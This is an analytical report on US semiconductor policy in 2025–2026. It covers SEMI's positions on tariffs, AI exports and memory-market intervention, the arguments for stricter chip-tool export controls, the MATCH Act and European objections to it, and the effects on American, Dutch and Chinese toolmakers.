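On tariffs, SEMI mostly asks the US government not to impose more than one on the same goods. The government has opened separate investigations into imports of chips, industrial machinery, polysilicon and other goods, and each can lead to its own tariff. Suppose a fab imports a $10 million machine subject to tariffs of 10% and 15%. It would pay $2.5 million in tariffs if both applied, but $1.5 million if only the higher one did. In its comments on robotics and machinery, SEMI also asked for exemptions where no US supplier is ready, lower rates for companies that invest in US factories, and an end date for each tariff.

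SEMI got some of this in January 2026, when President Trump put a 25% tariff on certain advanced computing chips but exempted some uses. SEMI (2026) praised the "targeted approach" and the rule against stacking tariffs, which it said was consistent with its advocacy. The president also signalled that broader tariffs might follow. When the Supreme Court struck down a different set of tariffs on 20 February, SEMI cited its $1 trillion projection and asked for a predictable trade policy. SEMI's requests on tariffs and tax credits fit together, because a tariff on chipmaking tools works against a tax credit for the fab that buys them.

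The American AI Exports Program is meant to sell complete packages of US AI technology abroad through groups of companies. In its December 2025 response, SEMI wanted these packages to include chipmaking technology, older chips, and energy and environmental control systems. It also wanted industry to lead the groups, and it proposed support from the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, two federal agencies that finance business abroad. Including older chips is reasonable, since AI servers need them for tasks such as managing power. The case for chipmaking tools is weaker, because a foreign buyer of an AI data centre has no use for an etching machine. The response also called for safeguards against misuse or diversion, which is the only mention of the risks of AI itself in SEMI's policy posts.

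### The letter on memory chips

By the summer of 2026, companies that build AI data centres were buying so much memory that other customers were running short. They mostly want high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking as many as a dozen chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones. It moves data to the processor much faster than ordinary DRAM does. Both kinds start as DRAM wafers, so a memory maker that produces more high-bandwidth memory has less capacity for phones, laptops and cars until it expands.

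On 1 July SEMI wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, urging the administration to avoid "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions" (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). It warned that such interventions could worsen the memory shortage (Wang, 2026, *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market*). SEMI said the industry expected to expand memory capacity by 19% a year, doubling it in four years, but that demand would still exceed supply.

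SEMI proposed narrower measures instead. It wanted the White House to push for tax deductions or credits that would make consumer electronics cheaper, and it supported the long-term contracts under which some companies buy memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, the world's three largest DRAM makers, are members of SEMI and profit from high memory prices.

The warning could be right despite their interest. If the government capped the price of ordinary DRAM, memory makers would have a reason to switch even more of their production to high-bandwidth memory, and phone makers would get less of the ordinary kind. Capping both kinds would avoid this but would cut the profits that pay for new fabs. High prices seem to be attracting investment. In its mid-2026 forecast, SEMI expected sales of DRAM equipment to rise 39% in 2026, to $38.8 billion, and to reach $56.9 billion in 2028.

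Buyers can reply that they need memory now. S&P Global predicted in December 2025 that DRAM for vehicles could double in price by the end of 2027, and Apple raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads in June 2026, according to Deutscher. A carmaker needs only a little memory for each car but can't finish the car without it. Higher prices also can't speed up expansion much while chipmaking machines are scarce. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, but it expects to fall short of demand in both years. While the shortage of machines lasts, some of what buyers pay will increase memory makers' profits without speeding up expansion. This is a reasonable case for a temporary measure, such as reserving a small part of output for carmakers, though officials would have to choose which other buyers go without.

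SEMI's remedies would do little for these buyers. A tax credit for laptops would increase demand for memory while makers can't produce much more of it. Memory prices would probably rise further, and much of the public money would end up with memory makers. Long-term contracts give a buyer certainty and help a memory maker finance a fab, but they suit large customers best and can leave less memory for everyone else.

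SEMI opposes intervention in the memory market but asks for a 35% tax credit, which is meant to change companies' decisions about capacity. Someone who mainly wants more chips could hold both positions, because a subsidy for fabs adds supply and a price cap may reduce it. In that case, SEMI's objection is to interventions that discourage investment, not to distortion as such, and it should say so. But this principle doesn't explain the tax credit for consumer electronics, which would raise demand during a shortage. The simplest explanation for all three positions is that each would bring SEMI's members more money.

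## The case for stricter controls and the evidence on the disputed points

People who want stricter controls argue that China can't make advanced AI chips without American, Dutch and Japanese tools, and that the current rules still let it buy too many of those tools. They agree with SEMI that US-only controls send business to foreign rivals, but they propose a different remedy. SEMI has asked Washington to grant more licences if the allies won't match American rules, while supporters of stricter controls would apply the American rules to the allies' companies. The MATCH Act, which was still before Congress in early December 2026, would do this.

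### Why tools, and why the whole country

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made the security case to a House subcommittee in November 2025. In his written testimony, *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), he argued that the United States can keep AI chips from China only as long as China can't make them itself. Tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, and five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80–85% of the world market for them. McGuire estimated that China's best AI chip had a fifth of the processing power of the best American one, and that the figure would fall to 4% by the end of 2027 if Huawei and Nvidia followed their published plans. He also cited military uses of advanced chips, such as autonomous weapons and simulations of nuclear weapons.

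China has no EUV machines from ASML, so its fabs print the finest layers in several passes with DUV immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to get a sharper image. The repeated passes are slow and spoil more chips, but the method works well enough to make some AI chips. Chinese companies bought 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, 70% of all it sold, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Dutch rules allowed these sales.

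McGuire's second argument was that companies can evade controls on named fabs. A blacklisted company can open a new fab under another name, and some fabs affiliated with Huawei stand across the street from blacklisted ones. The chipmaker SMIC says several of its new fabs make 28-nanometre chips, which are too old to fall under the strictest rules. McGuire told Congress that evidence suggested SMIC was pushing well beyond that, but he did not present it. Under a countrywide control, BIS would not need to know who owns a fab or what it makes, because no Chinese buyer could get the machine.

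A countrywide control would also stop sales to Chinese fabs that make chips for cars and washing machines. McGuire didn't see this as a drawback, because he wanted to control every tool that can handle 300-millimetre wafers, partly to keep China from dominating the market for older chips, of which it made 34% in 2023. That goal has little to do with AI, and pursuing it would cost toolmakers far more than a ban limited to DUV machines.

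McGuire also compared the controls of the United States with those of its two main partners as they stood in November 2025:

| What the control covers | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for advanced chips, to any Chinese buyer | Bars them, except for certain DUV machines | Bar the same tools, with the same exception |
| Other tools, to advanced Chinese fabs | Bars all of them | Bar only certain advanced ones |
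| Servicing at advanced Chinese fabs | Bars Americans from doing it | Largely allow it |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Bars sales to most of the big ones | Allow nearly all sales |

The difference on servicing may matter most. A ban on sales would leave China with the machines it already has, including at least 120 immersion machines bought in 2021, 2022 and 2024. McGuire thought China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers. If that is right, a servicing ban would reduce the number of AI chips China makes now, while a sales ban would mainly limit how many more it could make later.

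McGuire told Congress, as evidence that controls work, that China's best fabs were two generations behind the leaders in 2019 and three generations behind by late 2025. He was partly judging his own work, since he had worked on these policies at the White House and the State Department. The leaders might also have pulled ahead without the controls. The ban on EUV machines, which the Dutch government adopted in 2019 after the first Trump administration persuaded it to, is probably the control with the clearest effect. SEMI could cite this ban too, because it was narrow, covered the only supplier and came about through diplomacy.

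### What the MATCH Act would do

The original House bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, BIS and the State Department list the tools and fabs to control. The tools are those that China and a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran, don't make in high volume and at comparable quality. They include all DUV immersion machines. The fabs are those that make advanced chips, plus any that belong to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC or CXMT. Chinese toolmakers' factories are on the list as well.
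2. American diplomats ask the other supplier countries to keep the listed tools out of China altogether, and to stop supplying and servicing the listed fabs. Servicing includes remote work such as software updates.
3. After 150 days, the agencies either certify to Congress that all of these countries have complied or name those that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
4. The United States applies its own controls to companies in the countries that haven't complied. The controls cover any machine with American parts, or with a chip that someone designed or made using American technology.

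Foreign companies that already have fabs in China could still buy tools for them. The United States could lift its controls on a country's companies once that country adopted matching ones, and the law would expire after five years.

ASML could hardly redesign its machines to escape the fourth step. McGuire argued that every tool contains an advanced chip and that nobody can make such a chip without American technology. His argument also weakens SEMI's warning about design-out, because foreign companies gain little from removing American parts if the rules cover their machines anyway. But in the long run, such a rule would give allied countries a reason to develop chips without American technology.

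The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Representative Baumgartner of Washington state had offered a softer text for that meeting, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). It gives allies 240 days instead of 150, with a possible 60-day extension, and replaces the policy of refusing all licences with a "presumption of denial", so BIS could grant one in an exceptional case. An amendment also removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which etch wafers at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

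The April text also addresses a complaint from American toolmakers. Under one clause, nothing in the act directs the agencies to impose controls that the allies' rules don't match in practice. Another bars the Commerce Secretary from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

Baumgartner proposed a similar text in June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add it to the House version of the annual defence bill. Lawmakers often use this bill to pass measures that might fail alone. In July, sources told a news outlet that the Senate's defence bill would include the MATCH Act, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks. The act still looked unlikely to become law until November, when revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters, according to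 Reiners's *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating the text as of 25 November, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). It was still before Congress on 4 December, according to The Munich Eye's *EU concerned over US legislation impacting chip industry*.

If the president signed the June version on 20 December 2026, for example, the allies would have until 17 August 2027 to match the controls, or until 16 October with the extension. Chinese fabs could use those months to stockpile machines, a risk the bill mentions. Passing the bill would not guarantee strict enforcement either. Reiners expected the White House to have discretion over how aggressively to apply the law, and President Trump has tried to keep good relations with China.

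### Rules agreed and rules imposed

SEMI, McGuire and the bill's sponsors all want the United States and its allies to have similar rules. American toolmakers would compete on equal terms with allied toolmakers whether the allies agreed to these rules freely or under pressure. ASML and Tokyo Electron would lose Chinese sales either way, but in a negotiation their governments could bargain over which machines the rules cover.

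The Dutch government objects mainly to the pressure. In *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the Dutch parliament's record of written questions, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told the MP Hoogeveen in May that each country is responsible for its own export controls. He said the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns in general. But EU law requires it to treat countries neutrally and judge each licence application on its merits, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial for all of China. The bill does accept other policies with "the same practical effect", so the Dutch could keep their law and refuse nearly every application, though it would be difficult to call that case-by-case judgement.

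Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in the dispute at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited Politico. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Before a summit on 2 December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

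Šefčovič also said there was no leakage from the EU's controls, but McGuire's main complaint was about machines and services that Dutch rules allow companies to sell. Both could be right, because a country can enforce its rules perfectly and still allow exports that Washington wants to stop.

ASML could also face Chinese countermeasures for obeying the American rules. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June about a Chinese decree that permits countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. China has announced a list of foreign organisations and people who help carry out such laws. A company that stopped servicing Chinese fabs to comply with American rules might be put on that list, while one that kept servicing them would risk American penalties.

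The case for compulsion is that persuasion has been slow. After years of talks, the Dutch and Japanese rules still had the gaps that McGuire listed. He cited as a model the 2022 controls on Russia, which Washington applied worldwide, exempting countries that adopted their own. But those countries already wanted to punish Russia for invading Ukraine. European governments have no comparable wish to hold back China's AI industry, and Reiners warned that coercion could strengthen anti-American politicians in Europe. The threat might still work better than the law itself if it gets the Dutch to restrict servicing before the deadline.

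The MATCH Act would achieve much of the tightening of allied countries' export controls that SEMI asked for in January 2023. It would also impose broad countrywide limits, although SEMI has consistently asked for narrow controls. Neither request amounts to a position on the bill.

### How much business foreign rivals gained

The best evidence for SEMI's claim about foreign rivals comes from supporters of stricter controls. McGuire cited a congressional investigation of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to Chinese customers that American companies could not freely supply. These sales more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the two companies' total sales to China grew by 50%.

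But the combined figure overstates what American toolmakers lost. ASML mainly sells lithography machines, which no American company makes, so most of its extra sales can't have replaced sales by Applied Materials, Lam or KLA. Tokyo Electron does compete with them. Its sales to China were just over $5.5 billion in 2024. If they had grown by 50% since 2022, as the two companies' combined sales did, the increase would be about $1.8 billion. That would equal about 9% of the three American companies' 2024 tool sales in China, which exceeded $20 billion.

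This is only a rough guide. Tokyo Electron may have gained more from restricted fabs and lost other customers, and smaller Japanese and Chinese toolmakers may have won orders too. American companies also kept some of the restricted business. Until December 2024, a loophole let their foreign subsidiaries sell certain tools to some blacklisted fabs without a licence. Five fabs now under comprehensive US controls were among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024.

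US-only controls helped foreign rivals, but American toolmakers did not lose the Chinese market. China still provided about 40% of every major toolmaker's revenue in 2024. After BIS closed the loophole, American sales to restricted fabs slowed within three months. Foreign rivals may have gained more since then, because the rule that closed it exempts the Netherlands and Japan.

### China's own toolmakers

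ASML says a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking and so defeat its purpose, according to 快科技. The company has an interest in this argument, but the mechanism is plausible. Without controls, a Chinese fab has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese machine. If it can't buy a foreign machine, it has to try the Chinese one, which gives the toolmaker money and experience to improve.

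American controls on Chinese fabs can't have started China's policy of replacing foreign tools, though they probably made the fabs more willing to follow it. The Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, called for greater self-sufficiency in chips three years before the United States first blacklisted a Chinese chipmaker, Fujian Jinhua.

The market figures don't separate the effect of export controls from that of Chinese subsidies. McGuire put Chinese toolmakers' share at 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world market in 2023, and said their share had more than doubled since 2020. That period includes the blacklisting of SMIC in 2020 and the broad rules of October 2022, but also years of subsidies. NAURA's revenue barely grew in the third quarter of 2026, so the latest results don't show a continuing surge. But one quarter at one company is weak evidence, and as of ChinaTalk's *Will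 the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which discusses the April bill, the United States had not substantively tightened its controls on tools since December 2024.

Stricter controls could also hold back Chinese toolmakers, which depend on foreign parts. McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that went on sale in 2004. Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of the systems inside the machines, and Japanese suppliers can still sell most of these systems to Chinese toolmakers. A ban on tools alone would give Chinese toolmakers more orders, but they would struggle to fill those orders if the allies also stopped selling parts. ASML's warning is therefore a stronger argument against a ban on finished machines alone than against the MATCH Act as its sponsors first wrote it, since that version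 also covered parts for Chinese toolmakers.

Even if controls speed up Chinese toolmaking, they can still slow Chinese chipmaking for years. Suppose China would need ten years to make good immersion machines if it could keep buying ASML's, and seven if it could not. A ban would bring Chinese machines forward by three years, but Chinese fabs would be unable to get good new machines for seven years. Someone who thinks the next few years will decide who leads in AI should accept that tradeoff more readily than someone who worries about a strong Chinese tool industry in 2040.

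### Revenue and research in the AI boom

American toolmakers' sales to China were $20 billion in 2024, about 40% of their revenue. If they lost all of those sales and normally spent 15% of revenue on research, as in the earlier illustration, they would have $3 billion less for research each year. The MATCH Act would cost them much less than that, because they already can't sell to China's advanced fabs and most of the tools they can still sell to other Chinese fabs aren't on the original bill's list of named machines, though the agencies could add to it.

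Growth elsewhere can make up for much of such a loss. Applied Materials' revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026 was 25% higher than a year earlier. If all three American companies grew at that rate from a combined base of $50 billion, they would add $12.5 billion in a year, more than half of what they sold in China in 2024. So losing Chinese orders during a boom would probably slow the growth of research spending rather than reverse it.

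ASML shows how quickly a company's dependence on China can fall. China accounted for 33% of its revenue in 2025, and ASML expected about 20% in 2026, according to Hoogeveen's question to the Dutch government. If total revenue grew by half over the year, close to its growth in the third quarter, sales to China would fall by only 9%, and the drop in China's share would come mostly from higher sales elsewhere.

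The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). This is most of ASML's Chinese business, which at a fifth of revenue comes to about €9.3 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. Because ASML can't keep up with demand, it might sell some of the affected machines to other customers, but only the models they want. Those sales would not replace the income from servicing machines in China.

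Giving up Chinese sales costs toolmakers less during the boom, but a control imposed now could outlast it. Losing Chinese customers would hurt toolmakers most in a slump, when other fabs cut orders and companies look to cut research spending. The MATCH Act's five-year limit would reduce this risk only if Congress let the law expire.
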